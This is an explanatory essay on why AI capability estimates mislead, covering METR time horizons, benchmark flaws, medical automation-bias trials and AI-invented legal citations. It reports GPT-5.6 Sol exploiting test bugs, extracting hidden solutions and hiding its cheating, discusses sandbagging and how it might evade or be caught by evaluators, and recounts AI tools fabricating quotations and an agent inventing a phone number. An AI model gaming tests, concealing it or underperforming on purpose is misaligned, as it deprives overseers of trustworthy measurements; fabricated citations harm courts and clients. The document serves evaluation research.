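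The horizon shrinks quickly when the required success rate rises. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports METR figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on an older set of tasks, of about 55 minutes at 50 percent and 20 minutes at 80 percent. For Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger Anthropic model, METR's tracker lists at least 16 hours at 50 percent and about three hours at 80 percent. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current tasks include too few that are long enough. The 16-hour figure is therefore only a lower bound on Mythos's horizon at 50 percent.

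Three hours isn't a safe limit for unsupervised work either, since AI would fail one in five tasks of that length. A ward might want 99 percent reliability. If METR's curve had the usual logistic shape and passed through three hours and 16 hours, it would reach 99 percent at tasks of about four minutes. That estimate extends the curve a long way, into the range where it is least informative. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports that human working time strongly predicts how hard METR's tasks are for AI overall, but only weakly between 2 and 30 minutes. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) adds that horizons depend on the kind of task and on which people set the human times, so a horizon for software is weak evidence about work with drug doses.

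Tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a scoring rule can matter. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* describes how the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. It cheated more often than any other publicly available model METR had tested. METR (2026) calculated the model's 50 percent horizon in three ways.

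| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The middle interval is wide because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of what the model can do. It looked instead at other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and at the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

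It is sensible for a company that wants working software to count cheating as failure, because a copied answer is no use on a new problem. The choice is harder for a safety team. The estimate of 270 hours may be far too high, because finding a hidden solution does not show that Sol could have done weeks of honest work. But 11.3 hours may be too low, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Skill at getting round a test environment is also a concern in a model that could help with cyberattacks.

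### Errors that more testing leaves in place

Larch originally answered 400 of 500 questions correctly. At 95 percent confidence, the lower bound is about 77 percent and the upper bound about 83. Yet Larch got 60 percent on the ward and 95 percent for the outsiders, and sampling error cannot explain either result. With 50,000 questions of the same kind and the same score, the bounds would have narrowed to 79.7 and 80.3 percent, which would have made both the manager and the safety team more confident without making their estimates any more accurate.

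Such errors are systematic and can make estimates too high or too low. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) explains why benchmarks can overstate how well a system will perform in use. Even when no test questions have leaked into the training data, a task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train on, and many developers now train models on tasks that closely resemble benchmarks. A model that always guesses will score better on a multiple-choice medical exam than one that admits it doesn't know, but it will be a worse adviser to a doctor. Benchmarks also leave out the vague requests and changing conditions of real work.

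Kaur found some evidence of this mismatch by comparing two popular red-teaming benchmarks with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. Testers can't use a clean score on such a benchmark to put an upper limit on how often harm could occur in ordinary use, unless they have some reason to think its prompts resemble ordinary queries. The comparison did not cover real attackers' prompts, which the benchmarks might resemble much more closely.

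Other flaws make a system look weaker than it is. An agent that could do a job may fail the test because it meets a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots, or hits a limit on how often it may use a service. A wrong answer key has the same effect. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer-service benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

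Cost also lowers scores. In one experiment, it cost about $20,000 to have Anthropic's Claude write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. Testers can't afford to spend that much on each of hundreds of tasks, so they give each attempt a small budget. Kapoor and colleagues point out that testers need large samples only to measure average performance. To learn the most a system can do, testers can run a few long, difficult tasks in real settings, help the system past irrelevant obstacles and read its logs closely.

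In one test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. It also invented a phone number for the review form. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building the app and the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it.

Apple and a business that wanted to use the agent would take different lessons from the same run. The researchers warned Apple four weeks before they published, because agents may soon be able to flood the store with cheap apps. A business would worry more about the lost login details and the made-up number. It also could not estimate a success rate from one run. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments are hard to repeat and cannot be used to rank models, and that helping the agent makes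 it harder to tell how much it did alone.

### The elicitation gap and sandbagging

The elicitation gap is the difference between how well a system performs in a test and how well it could perform with the best set-up. The gap can be large even when each setting has only a small effect. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that if each of nine settings preserves 90 percent of a model's performance, and the losses are independent, only 39 percent remains.

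They also sketch a decline from 80.8 to 9.9 percent on a software repair benchmark as the set-up gets worse. Only three of the nine steps rest on direct comparisons, and each of those also switched to an older model, so nobody can say how much of the drop came from elicitation. The GPT-4 Turbo case is better evidence because the model stayed the same.

Refusals widen the gap further. If Larch declines to answer a question about viruses, a scorer will probably mark the answer wrong. The hospital is right to count that against Larch, since a refusal doesn't help a nurse. But the safety team cannot treat the refusal as inability, because an attacker may find a way past it. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that testers could gain an advantage over attackers by using versions of a model without safety training, or by training a model specifically to show a dangerous skill.

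Sandbagging is harder to correct because better questions may not reveal it. Someone who can tell red from green can answer an eye test as if they couldn't, but a colour-blind person can't fake the ability on a thorough test. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) argues mathematically for a similar asymmetry in AI models. A model that draws every distinction its evaluator draws can answer as a less discerning model would, and if it imitates that model exactly, no evaluator can detect the deception from the answers alone. Mahran concludes that a developer who infers from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability has to assume the model was cooperating.

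This result shows what is possible, not that any particular model is sandbagging. To imitate a weaker model perfectly, a model would need to know how its evaluator perceives its answers. Researchers have trained models to imitate a weaker one approximately, so a sharper evaluator might notice the difference. Mahran also cites experiments in which adding random noise to a model's weights exposed sandbagging, a method that does not rely only on the intact model's answers.

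### Old models, new conclusions

Readers make another systematic error when they apply an old model's results to current models. Gringras and Salahshoor examined how often this error could arise in their set of 18,574 papers, drawn from 112,303 database records for 2022 to early 2026. For 12,668 of the papers, they could compare the strongest model tested with the best one publicly available at the time. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score and puts GPT-5 at 150. In the median paper, the strongest model tested was 10.45 points behind, and the gap grew by about four points a year. For comparison, the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 scores 7.9 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

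The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, and most papers don't give a date. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed 180 days before publication, which gives a median gap of 10.45 points. The median would have been 14.84 if they had assumed the day of publication, and 3.83 if they had assumed a year before it. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score, the median was 3.52. These papers may not be typical, since medical researchers give dates far more often than coding researchers do. But 3.52 is the only one of these medians that doesn't depend on a guess about dates, so anyone who quotes 10.45 should quote it too.

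The audit has other weaknesses. Its search probably found only about 60 percent of the relevant papers in the two broad topics the researchers checked. A language model classified the papers, though two people checked a sample. A single score also hides differences between fields, so a model that is behind overall could be good at law or medicine.

Gringras and Salahshoor expected papers with negative conclusions to test more outdated models than papers with positive ones, but they found no such pattern. The audit gives readers a reason to check which model a paper tested, but not to assume that old models explain why so many researchers report that AI fails at something.

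### Testing for reliance and testing for hazard

The manager's question about ordinary cases and the safety team's question about the worst case also differ mathematically. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, shows that a limited set of tests can support a claim about performance across different environments if those environments overlap enough. It also proves that testing from the outside cannot, in general, guarantee that a rule such as "no prompt will ever get Larch to help make a weapon" holds in every case.

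The two decisions therefore need different protocols.

| | Test for reliance | Test for hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **Tasks** | A random sample of the cases users will bring | The steps an attacker would find hardest without help |
| **Set-up** | Exactly what users will have | The best prompts, tools, training and budget that a capable attacker could obtain |
| **What counts as success** | A correct first answer, with repeats and rewordings to check consistency | Any success that the testers can verify, in as many attempts as an attacker could make |
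| **Refusals and cheating** | Count as failures | Remove the cause and run the task again |
| **Figure to report** | A lower bound on success and an upper bound on dangerous errors | An upper bound on success, along with the result of a positive control |

The manager's standard for the ward was fewer than one wrong dose in a thousand. To support that at 95 percent confidence, she would need 2,995 answers with no errors, or about 4,740 with one. If nurses ask a hundred questions a night, a pharmacist who checks every draft for a month would review 3,000. She should continue the checks for longer, because questions about the same patient or drug are not independent. She would also have to watch what the nurses did with the answers, because they can misuse correct advice.

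For the hazard test, the tasks might include trials in which novices work with and without the model's help, or attacks on a simulated computer network. Suppose, as before, that one in ten models like Larch is dangerous. Suppose also that a positive control shows that expert campaigns find the capability 90 percent of the time when it is present, and that the experts never mistake a failure for a success. If one campaign fails to find the capability, the probability that Larch is dangerous is 1.1 percent, just above the safety team's standard of 1 percent. If a second campaign by a separate team also fails, the probability is about 0.1 percent.

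The second campaign adds that much only if the two teams would miss different things. If both overlook the same tool, or if Larch is sandbagging and the model in the positive control was not, the probability may hardly fall. The result also holds only for attackers who have no more skill, money or access than the testers had. Barnett and Thiergart note that if a model's weights leak or its developer publishes them, attackers are on essentially the same footing as the testers. The attackers would also have years, rather than weeks, to find what both campaigns missed.

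## Overestimates and underestimates in medicine

Larch's exam score caused harm only after a manager trusted it and nurses acted on Larch's answers. Most medical AI reaches patients in a similar way. Someone takes an exam score as a sign of clinical skill, a hospital buys the system or a worried person opens it at home, and then a doctor, nurse or patient decides whether to follow a particular piece of advice. People can overestimate or underestimate the system at any of these steps, and trials have shown some of the places where they do.

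### From exam score to purchase

Language models do much better on medical exams than on work that resembles a doctor's. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that advanced models score 84 to 93 percent on licensing exams and 45 to 69 percent on tasks based on clinical practice. The multiple-choice format accounts for some of the gap. In experiments the paper reviews, performance fell by an average of 39 percent when researchers removed the answer options, which doctors don't have when they diagnose patients. Models also beat chance when they saw only the options and not the question.

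Hospitals have also adopted systems without independent testing. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes how hundreds of US hospitals deployed the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers later checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Its users had not realised how poor it was, because doctors see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge an error rate from that.

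A system that is accurate at the wrong task can also mislead a buyer. Sánchez describes another commercial program, which selected patients for extra care by using their health spending as a proxy for illness. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program overlooked many Black patients. A hospital that checked only how well the program predicted spending would have missed this problem. In a simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

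### When the public asks for advice

A person who consults a chatbot at home has no pharmacist to check the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well such people do. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, one about a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering.

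The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned each to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models without a participant involved.

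| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | A little under half | No significant difference from people using a model |

People using a model were no better than the controls at choosing what to do, and worse at naming a relevant condition. The controls' odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which is where the "little under half" in the table comes from.

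Part of the problem was that people often gave the models incomplete information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out relevant facts, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of conversations, down from about 95 percent when they had the full scenario. The drop was even larger when participants then had to choose among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only a third were correct, and participants' final lists were hardly more accurate.

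The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but only one got the correct advice to seek emergency care. The other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without human participants would not have revealed this. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and a model sometimes scored above 80 percent while the people using it scored below 20 percent. They also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 percent of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

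The fall from 95 percent to under 35 concerns naming conditions. On what to do, the models averaged only 56 percent by themselves, so anyone who took the 95 percent as a sign of safe advice had overestimated them even before patients were involved. The participants were also paid £2.25 to imagine having symptoms of common conditions, and real illness might make people more careful or more confused.

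The trial ran from August to October 2024, and much stronger models were available by the time the results appeared in print in February 2026. Citing it as evidence about current chatbots would be the mistake Gringras and Salahshoor warn against. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but say it is unclear whether their users would do better too. More medical knowledge alone could not have helped much with naming conditions, because the models already did this successfully 95 percent of the time when given all the facts. To improve users' results, a newer model would have to be better at asking questions and at making its best suggestion stand out.

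### Automation bias

Doctors are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it, even though they know more about medicine than the public and might be expected to catch a model's mistakes.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each to a standard category for breast images. An AI system appeared to suggest a category for each one. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

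| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years' experience, still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that published the study.

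These figures don't show how often AI misleads radiologists at work. The experimenters made up the suggestions, and Sánchez notes that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. No patient's care depended on the readings. The table also compares readings made with wrong suggestions to readings made with right ones, rather than to unaided readings, so the drop includes any help the right suggestions gave.

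Experience may protect doctors more in other tasks. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery, on brain scans. Without AI, inexperienced readers called 63 percent of a set of scans unremarkable. When AI falsely flagged an aneurysm on the same scans, they called only 23 percent unremarkable. Very experienced readers called 63 percent unremarkable both times, but this result is based on only 30 readings.

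AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez reports an experiment that tested ten British breast-screening readers on cancers that an AI system had missed. The readers caught a median of 71 percent of these cancers when they worked unaided, but only 39 percent when they could see the system's prompts. They seem to have taken the lack of a prompt as a sign that there was no cancer.

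A language model's fluent prose may be more persuasive than a mark on a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73.3 percent, against 84.9 percent for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, the doctors scored about 28 points lower on those cases. The errors affected doctors despite their training, though the trial had no untrained group to show whether the course helped.

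Showing sources does not solve the problem either. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, an assistant that looks up and cites medical literature, running on Llama 4 Scout, a newer model than those in the Oxford trial. The 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and citations and could revise their own. When CORA was wrong and they had been right, they gave up their answer in 15 of 23 cases where they thought a citation supported CORA, and in 2 of 25 where they thought none did. The numbers are small, but the large difference suggests that a wrong answer is especially dangerous when it comes with a plausible source.

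The form of an explanation matters too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with or without help from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses gained little or nothing. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they gave it as their answer 63 to 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 was right somewhat more often when it reasoned step by step, which may explain some of the gain. In cases where its advice was equally good in every format, the researchers found no significant benefit from the reasoning.

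A doctor may give the same wrong diagnosis as an AI system without having followed it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) recorded their system's suggestion even when the doctor could not see it. When the system was wrong, unaided doctors made the same mistake 38.8 percent of the time, compared with 55.8 percent for doctors who saw the suggestion. The difference of 17 points is a fairer estimate of overreliance than the full 55.8 percent, but with only 13 doctors it could be due to chance.

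### Good advice that doctors set aside

Nobody is likely to file an incident report when a doctor ignores a correct AI suggestion. Controlled trials can count these cases because the researchers know the correct diagnosis.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, had 50 doctors work through complex written cases with their usual reference sources, and randomly gave some of them access to GPT-4 as well. Sánchez gives the median scores as 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without. The confidence interval for the model's effect runs from 4 points worse to 8 points better, so it may have helped the doctors modestly. But GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, so they clearly missed most of the benefit it could have provided. The trial didn't measure why, but they may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted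 their first impressions.

Later trials have found more benefit from doctors using AI. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care in a second trial by Goh's group, though they took longer. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Neither trial showed that doctors with AI did better than AI alone.

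In the CORA study, physicians were right on 70.8 percent of their 736 answers before they saw CORA's advice and 82.6 percent afterwards. Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that CORA itself was right about 87.5 percent of the time. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians failed to take the correct answer in 61 of 171 cases. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, they switched to a wrong answer in 17 of 48. Physicians therefore lost more than three times as many right answers by ignoring good advice as by following bad advice.

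The physicians would have scored higher by accepting everything CORA suggested, but routinely doing so on a ward would be risky. Their questions came from published benchmarks, which Llama 4 may have seen in training. On questions that Chanda and colleagues wrote from more recent case reports, CORA with Llama 4 scored only 62 percent. Part of the drop may be because those questions offered no answer options.

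Figures for a model alone can also mislead because a written case already contains the examination findings and relevant history, which a doctor would normally have to collect. The Oxford trial shows how much information can go missing when an untrained person supplies it. AI can work alone more safely when it gets everything it needs directly. Sánchez reports that in a trial with 900 diabetic patients, a system that screens for eye disease caught 87.2 percent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of patients without it, with no specialist reading the images.

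### What patients lose when hospitals decline AI

In the MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women in Sweden's screening programme to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method, in which two radiologists read each one. Reading with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 for the standard method, with 44 percent less reading work. A manager who had read only Dratsch and colleagues would probably keep AI out of breast screening, and a programme that screens 100,000 women could then miss about 140 cancers that reading with AI would have found.

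Finding more cancers would be less impressive if many were harmless or if the system missed dangerous ones. AI support produced no more false positives than standard reading, and the rate of cancers found between screening rounds was no worse with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women) than without it (1.76). The trial didn't measure deaths or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm, so we don't yet know how many lives such a system would save.

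MASAI is consistent with Dratsch and colleagues, whose experiment shows how readers behave when the advice is wrong. MASAI averages over all the cases a real system handles, most of which the system presumably gets right. Both results matter to a hospital, but the decision to adopt depends on the average, weighted by how bad each kind of error is.

AI can also help doctors during colonoscopy, but routine use may weaken their skill without it. In a randomized trial with 685 patients, a system that points out growths on the video raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. But in four Polish centres where doctors had begun using such systems routinely, the detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent within months. The Polish study compared two periods without a control group, so a change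 in the patients could explain the fall. If doctors did lose skill, a hospital assessing such a system would need to consider how well they perform when it is down.

AI can also improve care without making any diagnosis more accurate. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals. A chatbot interviewed patients and wrote a report for the specialist they were about to see. Consultations lasted 3.1 minutes on average, compared with 4.4 without the chatbot, and patients found it easier to communicate with the doctor. The researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's conclusions into their notes and found none. Specialists rated the reports far more useful than the usual ones, but the usual ones gave only the patient's age and sex. The trial didn't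 show whether patients' health improved.

The chatbot in the Chinese trial ran on a small GPT-4 model, from roughly the same generation as the models in the Oxford trial. In Oxford, patients decided what to mention and which suggestions to believe, while in China the chatbot asked the questions and a specialist judged the answers. This difference may explain why the Chinese trial found a benefit and the Oxford trial did not, though the two trials measured different things.

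### A thousand patients

Whether a hospital gains from AI depends on how often its doctors are right without it, how often the AI is right when they are wrong, how often it is wrong when they are right, and how often they accept its advice in each case. Suppose a ward's doctors correctly diagnose 700 of 1,000 patients on their own. The AI system, Larch, gives the right diagnosis for 80 percent of the patients they misdiagnose and a wrong one for 10 percent of those they diagnose correctly. The doctors switch to Larch's answer in 65 percent of the cases where doing so would correct an error and 40 percent of the cases where it would introduce one. These rates are similar to those in the CORA study.

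Larch gives good advice on 240 of the 300 patients whom the doctors would have misdiagnosed, and the doctors accept it for 156. It gives bad advice on 70 of the other 700, and they accept it for 28. The number of correct diagnoses therefore rises by 128, from 700 to 828.

| For every 1,000 patients | Correct without AI | Errors corrected | Right answers overturned | Correct with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
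| Ward doctors | 700 | 156 | 28 | 828 | 870 |
| The same doctors, but they accept only 20% of right advice and 10% of wrong | 700 | 48 | 7 | 741 | 870 |
| Specialists who accept advice as readily as the ward doctors | 950 | 26 | 38 | 938 | 895 |
| Ward doctors with a weaker model | 700 | 78 | 84 | 694 | 610 |

The sceptical doctors in the second row avoid 21 mistakes that the first group makes by following Larch, but they miss 108 corrections, so 87 more of their patients get a wrong diagnosis. They would still look like the safer group if they were judged only by how well they resist bad advice.

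The specialists do worse with Larch than without it, although they use the same model as the ward doctors and are no more gullible. They make so few errors that accepting Larch's suggestions introduces more errors than it corrects. At these acceptance rates, Larch improves the accuracy of doctors who are right less than about 93 percent of the time and reduces it for those who are right more often. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this effect among 28 physicians. Suggestions from ChatGPT-o1 made the less experienced physicians more accurate at diagnosing rare blood diseases but did not significantly help the specialists.

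In the last row, the weaker model gives correct advice on only 40 percent of the doctors' errors and wrong advice on 30 percent of their correct diagnoses. It does slight harm overall, and would do more harm if the doctors trusted it more.

In all these totals, every wrong diagnosis counts equally. By the expected-cost rule, the ward doctors should still refuse Larch if overturning a correct diagnosis does more than 5.6 times (156 ÷ 28) as much harm as correcting a wrong one prevents. That could happen if Larch mostly corrected diagnoses of minor rashes but sometimes led doctors to abandon a correct diagnosis of melanoma.

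### Comparing with current care

The most useful figure for a hospital is how well its own staff perform with the system compared with how they perform now. The system's accuracy alone isn't enough to work this out, because even a model that outperforms the doctors may barely help them, and a less accurate one can help if they can tell when it is right. A list of the system's errors isn't enough either, because doctors also make errors. Sánchez cites estimates that diagnostic errors affect about 12 million US outpatients a year, and that about 795,000 people in the US die or are permanently disabled because of such errors.

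Trials often compare AI with something worse than current care. Cusacovich and colleagues found that doctors using their system had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 percent of consultations, compared with 62.3 percent for doctors without it, who were not allowed to look anything up. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the system. In the CORA study, each physician answered every question twice, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. Goh and colleagues gave both groups their usual reference sources, and the model added only 2 points.

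For Larch's manager, current care is what nurses do at night without it. If they phone a pharmacist who answers within minutes, Larch has to do better than the pharmacist. If they wait three hours for a busy doctor, or guess, a system that is right less often than the pharmacist could still prevent harm. Once the supervised month had shown that Larch was safe enough to try, she could randomly choose which nights it was available and count the wrong doses that reached patients and the hours patients waited. She would want to include nights when Larch was switched off after long use, to see whether the nurses had stopped checking doses themselves. Fear of lawsuits could still distort her staff's choices. Sánchez points out that a doctor may face a claim either for following wrong advice or for rejecting right advice.

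## Overestimates in legal work and hiring

Lawyers and employers also act on AI output without checking it, but a lawyer's mistakes are easier for others to catch. The judge and opposing counsel can look up any case the lawyer cites. A good applicant who gets a low score from a hiring tool usually receives a form letter, and no one has a similar way to check the score.

### How an invented case reaches a court

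The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a personal injury suit against an airline. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's online database of court decisions, records that the plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the judge and the airline's lawyers questioned these decisions, the plaintiff's lawyers stood by them and filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith, fined them and their firm $5,000, and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

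*United States v. Farris* (2026), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, concerns a lawyer with a clean 40-year record who was appealing a client's drug sentence. A member of his staff uploaded the trial documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool that the legal publisher Westlaw makes for lawyers, and the lawyer then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges grew suspicious because the brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". They found that three quotations did not appear in the cited sources, although the sources were real. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, when the court had upheld that sentence.

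Six hours of editing did not expose these errors, probably because an invented quotation reads just like a real one. The lawyer would have had to open the sources to catch them. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, took him off the case and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait while a new lawyer wrote new briefs.

In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) observes that AI tools now often attach false quotations or statements of law to real cases. These errors are harder to notice than the fake cases in *Mata*. The brief before her contained 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements, including a false claim that the other side had never served a particular motion. The court fined the lawyer $2,500, partly because she gave misleading answers about how she had written the brief.

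Some lawyers use AI to check for AI errors. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result unread, with seven false or misrepresented quotations still in it. In a New York trademark case, a lawyer ran his brief through three rounds of AI review but never looked up the citations himself, according to the National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). Fourteen of the 60 cases it cited did not exist. After he filed more false citations, the judge entered a default judgment against his client, who lost the case without a trial.

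Opponents and judges miss invented citations too. Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) describes an appeal in which a lawyer copied two nonexistent cases from someone else's brief, and the court criticised opposing counsel for not noticing. Charlotin lists a Georgia murder appeal in which the state's supreme court threw out a trial court's order and suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it. Charlotin also lists a Quebec arbitration award that a court annulled because the arbitrator had relied on nonexistent authorities.

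A draft can be mostly accurate and still be unfit to file. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* recounts a New York appeal with 23 fake citations, in which the lawyer argued that 90 percent of his citations were accurate. The court fined him $5,000. If each citation independently has a 90 percent chance of being right, a brief with 20 citations has a 12 percent chance of containing no errors. A reader who finds one fake citation also has to check all the others.

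### What Charlotin's database counts

On 10 October 2026 Charlotin's database listed 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal data company that downloaded it two days later. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of about 712 at the end of 2025. The database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. Many of the decisions led only to a warning.

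People without a lawyer account for 885 of the US entries, and lawyers account for 587. The number of entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Vaquill found a professional sanction in only 116 of the lawyers' entries. Where a court ordered a payment, the median was $3,000.

These figures cannot show how often AI tools make mistakes or how often lawyers file them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many hallucinations go unnoticed, that judges do not mention all the ones they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI, either. The 361 decisions would be 0.36 percent of such filings if there were 100,000 in 2026, and 0.036 percent if there were a million.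 If courts wrote about only one bad filing in ten, the true shares would be ten times as high.

Comparisons between tools have the same problem. The Straits Times reports that the data suggest specialised legal tools are more reliable than general chatbots. Of the 117 US lawyer entries that name a tool, Vaquill counts about 57 that mention ChatGPT or another GPT model and 30 to 40 that mention a product sold to lawyers. But if lawyers used ChatGPT for twice as many filings as those products, the products would have slightly more entries per filing. The tool is unknown in four-fifths of the entries.

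Even the trend is hard to interpret. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Lawyers may have started checking more, or the tools may have improved. Judges may also have tired of writing about the problem, or missed errors that had become subtler.

### Testing the legal tools directly

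To estimate error rates, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested GPT-4 and three products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, on over 200 legal questions. They registered the questions in advance so that they could not drop inconvenient ones. They checked every answer and counted it as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported it.

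The three legal products hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of the questions. They did better than GPT-4, but LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A linked citation can lead to a real case that does not support the sentence it follows. According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Charlotin later reviewed such marketing and found that most of the main vendors had overclaimed and eventually backed away, at least implicitly.

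All three products used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database and gives the documents it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. This helps when the search finds the right documents, but legal texts with similar wording may come from the wrong state or no longer be good law. In answer to a preliminary test question, LexisNexis's tool applied an abortion standard that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

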